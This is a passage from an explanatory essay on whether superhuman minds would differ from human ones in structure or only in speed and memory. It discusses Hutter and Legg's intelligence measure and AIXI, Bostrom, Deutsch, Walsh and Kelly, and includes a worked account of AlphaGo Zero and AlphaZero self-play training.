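n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2) ÷ 6 triples.

Four facts therefore make 6 pairs and 4 triples, while a thousand facts make 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples.

Those totals alone do not amount to a structural difference. Any three of the facts fit into human working memory, so a person could write all thousand on cards and go through every combination of three. At one combination a second, this would take a little over five years without sleep. A mind 10,000 times faster would finish in less than five hours.

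The structural difference appears when facts matter only in larger groups. A thousand facts make about 8.25 trillion groups of five, and a person who can hold four items in mind cannot hold any of those groups without chunking. Halford's participants reached about this limit, doing no better than chance on five-way interactions. A mind with room for a thousand items could hold any of the groups and still be far below its limit.

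Most of the combinations would be worthless, however. The price of eggs has nothing to do with the colour of the oven gloves, and adding the day's weather does not connect them. Some combinations would also be misleading, because they would look meaningful by chance. If one unrelated combination in a thousand seemed to show a pattern, a thousand unrelated facts would produce about 500 false connections among pairs and about 166,000 among triples. A mind that took them all seriously would understand the bakery less well than the baker does.

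Choosing what to work on matters as much as capacity. Lenat's program AM slowed down a hundredfold or more when it chose tasks at random from its whole agenda, although its concepts and operations were unchanged. Hutter similarly notes that theorem provers can produce one true statement after another without identifying which are worth having. He also notes that a library of all possible books would contain no information, because a reader would have to describe the book they wanted so exactly that finding it would be no easier than writing it.

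People choose what to consider partly by ignoring detail, with the help of chunks and abstraction layers. A mind with a larger memory would have less need to ignore detail, but it would have far more combinations to choose from. With a thousand-item memory and only a human sense of relevance, it might spend most of its time on coincidences. A mind with an ordinary memory could do very well if it had a much better sense of relevance, but neither Vinge nor Yudkowsky explained where that sense would come from.

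### Speeding up the mind, the world or both

In his paper, Hutter describes a mind as an agent that receives information from an environment and acts on it. He starts with speed and asks what happens when the agent, the environment or both run faster.

If a mind and its world speed up by the same amount, the relation between them stays the same. Simulated people in a simulated world would not notice if their computer became faster. If they could look out at our world, they would see us slow down, but we would not seem any less intelligent.

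If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action but has less time to think about it. For example, a baker whose oven, suppliers and customers all respond instantly can test many more recipes, so her decisions are better informed, but she makes them with less reflection. Hutter expects that an agent with fixed computing power can use only a limited amount of information.

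Speeding up only the agent has the opposite effect. The baker has a lot of time to think between test cakes, and information arrives slowly by her own clock. Her decisions become better reasoned but less informed. Hutter also suspects, though with less certainty, that thinking can extract only so much from a given amount of information. To her customers, the baker makes better decisions than before in the same time. Whether she seems more intelligent or only faster depends partly on whether time is measured by her clock or theirs.

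Extra computing can improve a program's answers. Many AI programs are "anytime" algorithms, which can give an answer whenever they are stopped and usually give a better one if they run longer. A chess program that looks further ahead chooses better moves, and an observer who sees only the moves cannot tell whether the program has a faster processor or a better understanding of chess. Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs that always give the same answers is more intelligent, and concludes that there is no simple boundary between speed and intelligence.

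One way to draw a boundary is to use the measure of intelligence that Hutter had developed with Shane Legg. It scores an agent π by its performance in every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V is the agent's expected performance in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The agent and the environment take turns, with no time limit on the agent's turns, so two programs that always choose the same actions receive the same score however much their speeds differ. This is close to a mathematical version of the equal-speed test, except that it also gives the slower agent unlimited time. Because it measures only what an agent does, it cannot show whether two agents with the same score think in the same way.

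The measure also has a maximum. A theoretical agent called AIXI reaches it, but no real computer could run AIXI. Likewise, nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a player who never makes a mistake, and past that point players can differ only in speed. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although searching every line of play to the end is far beyond any computer. If humans were already close to the maximum for the world as a whole, a superintelligence could be faster and better informed than we are but not much more intelligent. Hutter doubted that we are so close but could not rule it out.

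He suggests what this would mean for people watching a simulated society that ran much faster than ours. If its members were near the maximum and people were not far below it, people could understand a recording of the society played in slow motion. If slow motion did not help, speed would not be the only obstacle. But data compressed as far as possible looks like random noise, so even if an efficient society had no ideas beyond human understanding, outsiders might be unable to make sense of the recording without knowing how to decompress it.

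Speed can also force a change in structure. Yudkowsky notes that nerve signals travel at up to 150 metres a second and that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. A signal can therefore cross the brain in roughly the time between two spikes, at least in theory. In a machine that takes a billion steps a second, even light travels only 30 centimetres in one step, so a signal between two processors 30 metres apart takes at least 100 steps. A large machine that ran at that speed would have to do most of its work locally and wait for signals from its distant parts. It could not be organised exactly like a brain, even if its builders wanted only a faster human.

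A new structure can also produce greater speed. Vinge observed that animals often solve problems no faster than natural selection does, whereas people can ask "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. People gain this speed from a new ability, carrying a model of the world with them. A reply in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* added that a machine could also run larger and more detailed simulations than a human mind can.

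### Bostrom's three forms

By 2014, writers had described several different ways for a mind to exceed ours. In *Superintelligence*, published that year, Nick Bostrom sorted them into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in the way it thinks. This last form is closest to Vinge's strong superhumanity.

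Collective superintelligence is the most familiar of the three, since companies and scientific communities already achieve things that no individual could. Bostrom expected it to do best on problems that divide into parts, such as running a large bakery chain or testing thousands of drugs. It would have less of an advantage when one mind has to hold the whole problem. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2002, writing that six people have a fair advantage over one person, but one person has "a tremendous advantage relative to six chimpanzees". If the members of a group shared information freely enough, however, the group might start to work as a single mind.

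Bostrom argued for quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people, and ants live in large, well-organised societies, but none of them has complex language or does much long-term planning. Human abilities do not depend entirely on living in a large civilisation, since small, isolated groups of hunter-gatherers have many of them. Bostrom concluded that the quality of human thinking must account for part of the difference. His argument improves on Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind because it compares real animals and covers brain size and social organisation as well as speed, but it does not show what the quality consists of. Cantlon and Piantadosi would attribute it to a greater capacity for processing information, which brain size alone does not measure.

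His next argument concerns people of normal intelligence who lack one particular ability, such as recognising faces or following a tune. General intelligence and a normal-sized brain are evidently not enough for these skills, which seem to require special circuits. If a person can lack a circuit that most people have, there may be other useful circuits that nobody has. A mind with one of them might have a talent unknown to humans, even with no more computing power than a human brain.

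This is the period's most direct argument for a difference that would remain at equal speed, because it requires neither a faster mind nor a bigger one. Even so, the circuits may be less specialised than they appear. Yudkowsky cites the psychologist Susan Carey's suggestion that the brain's system for recognising faces also supports other kinds of very fine visual expertise. People who cannot recognise faces also still know what a face is, and they often identify their friends by voice, hair or clothing. By analogy, a person who lacked some talent of a superintelligence might still understand what the talent was for and get some of the same results more slowly. The argument makes unknown talents plausible but gives much less support to the idea of concepts that people could never grasp.

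Bostrom also argued that each of the three forms could eventually produce the others. A speed superintelligence could do centuries of AI research in a short time and use the results to build a quality superintelligence, and a large enough collective could do the same. He therefore considered the three forms equal in what they could do indirectly, by first building something else, and counted human civilisation as their equal in this sense if people can eventually build a superintelligence of any kind. He considered quality superintelligence the most capable form in what it could do directly, because it could solve problems that the others could not solve in practice.

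That claim does not extend to dogs if Vinge was right that a dog's mind could run for a thousand years without coming any closer to building a human one. Bostrom's argument therefore requires people to have passed some threshold that dogs have not, which weakens the analogy between a dog's limits and ours. Passing that threshold would not remove our limits altogether, because being able to build a mind is different from understanding what it thinks. For example, Lenat wrote all of AM's heuristics and was still surprised by what it did.

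## Doubts about minds beyond human understanding, 2007 to 2017

Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all assumed that a better mind could understand things that humans cannot. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, rejected that assumption in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that people can understand anything that any mind can, so a machine could exceed them only in speed and memory.

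### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, quotes the reply at length, and Deutsch went through the reasoning again in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. His argument is roughly this:

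1. With enough time and memory, a human brain can run any program that any other computer can run.
2. Differences in hardware between minds therefore come down to speed and memory, and people can add more of both. They have done so for centuries with pencil and paper.
3. If another mind had a special circuit that humans lack, people could build a device that did the same job and connect it to their brains.
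4. People can go on creating explanations without limit, so they can understand anything that has an explanation. Deutsch calls them universal explainers.
5. An AI with general intelligence would also be a universal explainer, and there is no higher level for it to reach.
6. Such an AI could think faster than people and hold more in memory, but it could not have a concept that people are inherently unable to understand.

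The claims about hardware rest on the well-established theory of computation, but that theory covers only which programs a system can run. Deutsch extends universality from computation to understanding at step 4, which requires a separate argument.

He argues that anyone who believes in a realm that only superhumans could explain is in effect appealing to the supernatural, and might as well have kept the myths of ancient Greece. But he treats "people cannot explain it" as if it meant "it has no explanation". A chimpanzee cannot explain why a cake rises, even though the cause is an ordinary chemical reaction in the baking powder.

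Deutsch would answer that people are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not, but that is the point in dispute. He also complicated his case by telling Patel his guess that an ape's brain could hold a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. The ape could then learn quantum theory, but only after becoming a person. If people needed comparable changes to understand a superintelligence, Deutsch would be right that they could come to understand it, and Rees would be right that they can't as they are now.

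Patel also asked whether the more than a fifth of Americans who scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey could learn quantum computing. Scoring at that level meant that they could not do things like add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch thought they could learn it, except in cases of brain damage. He attributed the differences among people to culture and to what they want to learn, and mentioned relatives who had quickly picked up new languages when they were forced to emigrate. Patel thought hardware was a more plausible explanation, because identical twins who grow up apart have very similar IQ scores. The twin studies do not settle whether everyone could learn quantum computing, since people who learn at very different rates might all learn it eventually, though nobody has shown that they would.

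Deutsch concluded that humans and AIs "will never be other than equal" in every important sense. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticised that phrase in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016) because people have plenty of shortcomings now, whatever they could achieve in principle. In the comments on his blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, Häggström (2022) added that if being a universal explainer protected people from an army of robots, it would also stop him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. The anonymous commenter he was arguing with replied that Deutsch had never claimed such protection. Deutsch and Häggström could both be right, since Carlsen would win the game but could then explain his moves in a way Häggström could follow.

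Deutsch also accepted that technology could give minds more working memory, which counts as a structural difference, so his disagreement with Vinge is narrower than it looks. He believes that people can make up for a smaller working memory with tools, and that there is no further difference.

### A trillion operations by hand

The gap between computing and understanding is easier to see in an example. Suppose that a large language model performs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A model with 500 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would need about that many if it used each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A person could do the same work by hand. At one operation every ten seconds, without sleep, it would take

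10¹² × 10 = 10¹³ seconds, or about 317,000 years.

Producing a single token, which is a word or part of a word, would take roughly as long as our species has existed. A reply of 400 tokens would take about 127 million years.

With enough time and paper, the person would get the same answer as the machine without needing to understand any of it. They would see one multiplication after another, with no sign of whether the model was translating a poem or planning a delivery round. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions.

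A contributor to *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* uses the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but produces enormous numbers, to distinguish computing from understanding. Given an infinite notebook and infinite time, the contributor could probably compute its value for the inputs 5 and 5, but would not understand the result in the sense of fitting it into a picture of the world. The contributor adds that people can understand some things without computing them.

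Deutsch would probably agree with most of this but deny that it weakens his case. For him, understanding a process means having an explanation of it, not just carrying out its steps. In a passage on the Oxford Martin School's website, he cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which showed that apes can learn useful behaviours from each other without understanding their purpose. Similarly, the person with the pencil is only doing what a computer chip does. To understand the model, they would have to study it as a scientist studies nature, by guessing at explanations and testing them. A good explanation could be far shorter than a trillion steps, just as a physicist can explain why hot air expands inside a cake without following a single molecule.

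This is a good reply as long as a short explanation exists. If there is no shorter way to describe what a model does than to run it, Deutsch can say that there is nothing more to understand. The harder case is an explanation whose parts make sense only together, when there are more of them than a person can hold in mind. Halford's five-way interactions may be an example, since a statistician can calculate one without seeing what it means. Deutsch's reply works only if every explanation breaks down into pieces that people can understand one at a time and then put back together. Much of human science does, but that may be because people could only have discovered the parts that do.

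### Better equipment or a different mind?

Some recent sceptics argue that faster processing, a larger memory and instant sharing of knowledge would make a superintelligence more capable than people, but that it would still do the same kind of thinking. On this view, an AI could do enormous damage by making ordinary mistakes very fast and on a very large scale, even if people could understand every thought it had.

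In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins similarly says that in closed areas, such as games with fixed rules, computers can make discoveries that humans lack the endurance, speed or calculating power to make. Deutsch's argument also continues to win people over. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how his work changed the mind of someone who had for about a decade considered AI humanity's greatest threat.

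The usual reply is that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. In *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, one contributor argues that a limit on memory also limits which concepts and theories a mind can entertain. For example, an animal can recognise the pattern ABAB only if it can remember four items.

A notebook would work in place of a larger memory for ABAB, since an animal that could write might compare the marks two at a time. Another contributor is less sure about harder cases. Einstein said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone, but the important results still ended up in his head, where he could reason with them further. A young child could learn all the symbol manipulations needed for logic without knowing what they were for, and might not notice if one went missing. The same contributor accepts that a person whose brain gained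 new hardware very gradually might come to understand anything, but doubts that this person could go back and explain it to their earlier self.

The word "equipment" therefore covers two different things. Storage outside the mind helps with problems that people can break into parts. A larger working memory would also help with problems that they can't break into parts, so it is a structural difference even if people call it equipment.

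### Truths outside human concepts

The opposite of Deutsch's view is cognitive closure, the idea that some truths lie outside the concepts a given kind of mind can form. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between problems, which people can hope to solve, and mysteries, which are beyond them. He often used the example of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, because it cannot form the concept of a prime. Chomsky argued that the human mind is also a product of biology, and that the inborn structure that lets children learn a language quickly must make other kinds of learning difficult or impossible. He saw no reason why our ability to do science should be different.

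In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn defined closure more exactly. A type of mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to that property. McGinn believed that people are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. We find experiences only by looking inward and neurons only by looking at a brain, and he thought neither method could give us a concept that joins the two. But he also thought the link was an ordinary part of nature that another kind of mind might easily understand. This answers Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism, because it places the limit in the mind rather than in the world.

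McGinn's argument has its own weakness, because people have formed many concepts that they could not have got from looking inward or outward alone, such as curved space and quantum states. They reached these through mathematics and inference, which rats do not have. A long failure to explain something also proves little, since people failed for thousands of years to explain why children resemble their parents.

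Deutsch told Patel that anyone who claims something is impossible must explain why. Mathematicians can explain why some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from given axioms. Even then, he said, people can name an undecidable function and reason about its properties. Nobody has a comparable proof that human concepts have a particular limit. However, Deutsch has no such proof of his own position either, and he described it as a philosophical theory that no experiment could prove wrong.

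Experiments could still provide evidence for or against closure. Suppose a machine predicted the results of new chemical reactions far better than any chemist. Researchers could let the machine teach a group of chemists for years, with all the notes and computers they wanted, and then ask them to predict new cases without its help. The chemists would also have to say how each result would change under different conditions, because they might predict the results correctly just by following a memorised rule.

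If the chemists kept improving, they would probably just need more time. If they stopped improving well below the machine's level, the lessons might be inadequate. But if a second machine, trained separately and no faster, learned everything from the same lessons, the problem would seem to be the chemists' own limits. The case for closure would be much stronger if neuroscientists could identify what human concept formation lacked, since that would supply the explanation Deutsch asks for.

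Deutsch has accepted a test for general intelligence that could miss a mind with concepts beyond ours. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed the test at a public conversation, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. A future model would have to solve quantum gravity, the problem of combining quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and explain why it chose the problem and how it found the solution. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would convince him. A machine that solved the problem but could not make anyone understand how would fail the test, though a mind with such concepts might look like that from the outside.

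### One score for every mind

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their measure of intelligence was based only on what an agent achieves, not on what it understands. Hutter later used this measure in his thought experiments about speed.

After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, a number showing how well it is doing. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins while the agent guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and 0 and 2 heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best agent always guesses 1. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

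Legg and Hutter get from one game to intelligence in general by adding up the agent's expected rewards across all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. The total reward in any one environment is at most 1. The weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1 in 1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has about 1 in a million.

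The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Almost everyone who is asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

A specialist does badly on this measure. Legg and Hutter point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue, the chess computer that had beaten him, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. They had already said in the magazine The World of Intelligence (2005) that Deep Blue would get a very low score.

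Agents with opposite talents can get the same score. For example, one 10-bit environment might reward good recipes and another good delivery plans. An agent that earns 0.8 for recipes and 0.2 for deliveries adds 1 ÷ 1,024 to its total, and so does an agent that earns 0.2 and 0.8. A third agent that earned 0.9 for both would rank higher, but no one could tell from the score whether it had a larger memory, better concepts or a completely different way of thinking. Legg and Hutter deliberately left the workings of the agent open, so it could be a program or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

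AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, initially treats every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with more weight on the simpler ones. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the descriptions that predicted them. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged across all the descriptions. No agent can have a higher weighted average, but Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI does not do best in every environment and that a specialised system may beat it on a particular set of tasks.

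Real programs can only approximate AIXI. These approximations improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains. AIXI also cannot model itself as part of the world it is trying to predict, because it considers only computable environments and is not computable itself. Researchers have since extended the theory to deal with this limitation.

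AIXI, the ideal at the top of this scale, is organised very differently from a human mind. With no limit on time or memory, it could compare every possible description of the world in full detail, and would not need chunks like "batter". But it may be a poor guide to real machines, which will always have limited time and memory.

The score is hard to determine. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can approach the exact value but never finish calculating it, which makes a practical test difficult to build. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Theorists often ignore this because a translator of fixed length can convert one language into another. But a 100-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language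 may matter in practice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that principle, it is unclear why success in simple worlds should count for so much more than success in complicated ones like ours.

### Walsh's fast dog

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) supposed that intelligence has some reasonable scale. He questioned the singularity, which he defined as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially. He noted that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

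Walsh's opening argument used Vinge's example of a dog. A dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess, so faster chips alone will not produce greater intelligence. In humans, at least, intelligence also takes many years of experience and training. Walsh's argument is compatible with the conclusion Vinge drew from the example. If speed adds so little, any large gain must come from something else, and a change in how the mind is organised is an obvious candidate. The example is a good argument against expecting a singularity from faster hardware alone, but not against one that starts with a better design.

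Walsh had other arguments that do apply to better designs. He distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving oneself, and observed that progress in speech recognition had not led deep learning systems to improve deep learning. That observation is less convincing now. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems already help produce better training data for their successors, though this is still far from a machine redesigning itself.

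He also expected diminishing returns. If a system with a score of 100 gains 50 points from its first redesign, 25 from the next and half the previous gain each time after that, it can keep improving forever without reaching 200. Walsh wrote that human intelligence may be nowhere near the limit, but that there is little reason to assume the limit is far above us either. Some problems would also remain out of reach for any mind, because no amount of computing can solve them.

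Walsh still expected machines to surpass people. In 2016 he predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people might have to painfully program much of it themselves.

### Many kinds of mind and no ladder

The writer Kevin Kelly rejected the scale of intelligence that Walsh had granted. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his website The Technium, he argued that intelligence consists of many different abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but is much worse than people at most other things.

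Kelly saw human intelligence as one specialised mixture of abilities among a vast number of possible ones. He expected AI to add new mixtures, much as aeroplanes introduced a way of flying that did not exist in nature. Early inventors studied the flapping wings of birds, but the machines that worked had fixed wings and propellers. Kelly thought new kinds of thinking might likewise solve problems that people cannot solve alone. He preferred to call such minds "extra-human" because they would be outside our experience but not necessarily above us.

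Kelly therefore doubted superintelligence for almost the opposite reason to Deutsch's. He thought machines would differ from us in structure and that this would be their main value. He also objected to arguments from universal computation, because they assume unlimited time and memory. Two systems may be able to run the same programs in theory, but their materials determine which kinds of thinking they can do well in the time available. For example, a person who needs 317,000 years to produce a token is not equivalent in practice to a language model.

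A mind could still be better than ours at everything, even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Suppose one baker scores 8 for flavour and 3 for accounts, while another scores 4 and 9. Which baker is better depends on how much each skill matters. But a third baker who scored 9 and 10 would be better than both, however the skills were weighted. The definition of superintelligence doesn't require a single scale either, since it describes a mind far ahead of the best humans on virtually every cognitive task.

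Kelly argued that such a mind could not exist, because every design involves trade-offs and a general-purpose tool never matches specialised ones. He pointed out that no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, even though machines as a whole can. Trade-offs are real when resources are fixed, as they are for a brain that has to fit inside a skull, but they matter less for a system that can add hardware or call on specialists. Genewein and colleagues allow that a superintelligence could consist of millions of instances working in parallel, which would let it combine many specialists in a way Kelly thought no single machine could.

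They also describe current AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and expect the abilities of future systems to stay uneven. This fits Kelly's picture of many separate abilities. It fits his claim about trade-offs less well, because the same general-purpose models have improved at many of those abilities at once.

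## What AlphaZero learned without human games, 2016 to 2025

Programs already play chess and Go far better than any person, and some of them learned without seeing any human games. Nobody has built the minds that Vinge, Deutsch and Kelly disagreed about, but researchers have looked inside these programs to find out whether they use the concepts people use, have concepts that people lack, or win mainly by checking more positions.

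### From human games to the rules alone

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. A player has about 250 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. In chess, a player has about 35 possible moves at each turn and a game lasts about 80 turns. With so many possibilities, a program needs a way to choose which moves to examine.

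AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, first learned to choose moves from human games. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it towards the moves that won. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo combined these networks with a search through possible continuations and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

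Oddly, the search worked better when the original network, which only imitated people, suggested moves than when the copy trained through self-play did. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play had trained the copy to favor a single best one.

In March 2016 a stronger version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game, now known as Move 37, completely surprised Lee and the commentators. DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, an article on the company's website, credits the move with overturning hundreds of years of thinking and quotes Lee as saying, "Surely AlphaGo is creative." Move 37 shows that a program can depart from the human games it learned from. It is weak evidence that programs can form concepts humans cannot grasp, because players at all levels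 have since studied it.

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list what they built in: the rules, a method of scoring finished games, an input shaped like the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing important. They let the program consider moves that fill in a player's own safe spaces, which all earlier programs had ruled out.

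Lenat's program AM needed about 250 heuristics to decide what was worth pursuing. AlphaGo Zero could do without them because every game ended in a win or a loss, and the network learned from the results which features of a position mattered. Vinge and Yudkowsky left open where a better sense of relevance would come from, and learning from results is one answer. It works most easily when the rules are exact and there is a clear winner.

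### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and improved by repeating five steps:

1. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a value for the position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.
2. A search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move, and each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates.
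3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often, and then does the same for the other side.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values come closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games.

The search has to divide its simulations between moves that have done well so far and moves it has hardly tried. At each point it follows the move with the highest total of

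Q + c × P × √T ÷ (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and T is the total number for all moves. The second term is an exploration bonus, scaled by the constant c.

Suppose a chess player has three legal moves, the search has run 16 simulations and c is 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the numbers might look like this:

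| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pawn | 0.6 | 11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Move the knight | 0.3 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Move the king | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The next simulation tries the knight move because it has the highest total, although the network's first choice was to take the pawn. If the network gives the new position a value of 0.45, the average for the knight move rises from 0.20 to 0.25. If the averages then stayed the same, about 30 of the first 100 simulations would be for taking the pawn, 69 for the knight move and 1 for the king move.

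These counts become the network's new targets. It had given the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training now pushes it towards 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01. Training does this by reducing an error,

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game, v the network's value for the position, π the target probability of each move and p the network's own probability. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large parameters.) If the network had valued the position at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first part would be 0.9², or 0.81. The second part would be about 1.01, and it would fall to 0.66 if the network matched the search exactly. One position changes the network only slightly, but AlphaGo Zero's first three days of training used about 1.4 billion samples.

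The loop turns slow calculation into quick judgement. After enough training, the network would suggest the knight move immediately, and the search could start from there and look further ahead. This is a very limited version of Yudkowsky's Perceptual Transcend, in which whole structures of thought become primitives.

A program that learns only from its own games could keep missing a good move because it never tries it. To reduce this risk, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search.

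### What the training produced

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had first learned from human games and had won 60 online games against top professionals without losing any.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to predict expert human moves. It remained better than the self-taught player at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours, which suggests that imitating people and playing well are different skills.

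AlphaGo Zero still rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, even though they are among the first things human beginners learn.

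AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports its results against a leading program in each game. AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6 against the chess program Stockfish. It won 91.2% of its games against the shogi program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

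The same learning method worked for all three games, but each game needed its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. AlphaZero's learning method was therefore general, but each trained player was as specialized as Deep Blue.

Speed mattered a great deal during training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. A person playing one game an hour without sleep would need about 5,000 years to play that many. So by the time AlphaZero played Stockfish, its judgement was already based on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime.

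### A thousand times fewer positions

Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second in the match, and AlphaZero about 60,000. AlphaZero won, and it won again with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined about a ten-thousandth as many positions. Its advantage therefore didn't come from examining more positions.

Stockfish at the time evaluated a position by adding up weighted features that people had written by hand, such as the worth of the pieces and the safety of the king. AlphaZero's network learned its evaluation from self-play and could treat the same feature differently in different positions. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaZero sometimes gave up pieces for a long-term advantage.

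The programs also combined their evaluations of positions in different ways. Stockfish scored each move by the best replies available to each side, so one badly misevaluated position could decide its move. AlphaZero averaged the values of many positions, which allowed some of the network's errors to cancel out.

But fewer positions did not mean less computing. Each of the network's main steps multiplies every number at a square, and at the eight squares around it, by learned weights. With 256 numbers for each square going in and 256 coming out, that makes

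9 × 256 × 256 × 64 ≈ 38 million multiplications.

The network has about 40 such steps, so evaluating one position takes around 1.5 billion multiplications. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores. If each ran at three billion cycles a second, Stockfish had about 2,200 cycles per position. AlphaZero almost certainly did more arithmetic in total, but used it to evaluate each position more thoroughly rather than to search more positions.

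AlphaGo Zero's neural network had very good immediate judgement, but the program needed search to become superhuman. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the full program scored 5,185. The network alone, playing its most probable move without looking ahead, scored 3,055. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. It would still have won more than a third of its games against the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which scored 3,144.

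Human players are even more selective. VentureBeat quotes DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, as saying that a grandmaster probably looks at only about 100 positions per decision. AlphaZero's win over Stockfish is good evidence that better judgement can outweigh a much wider search. It does not show that AlphaZero's judgement was better than a grandmaster's, because AlphaZero examined hundreds of times as many positions every second as a grandmaster does per decision.

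### Human concepts in a self-taught network

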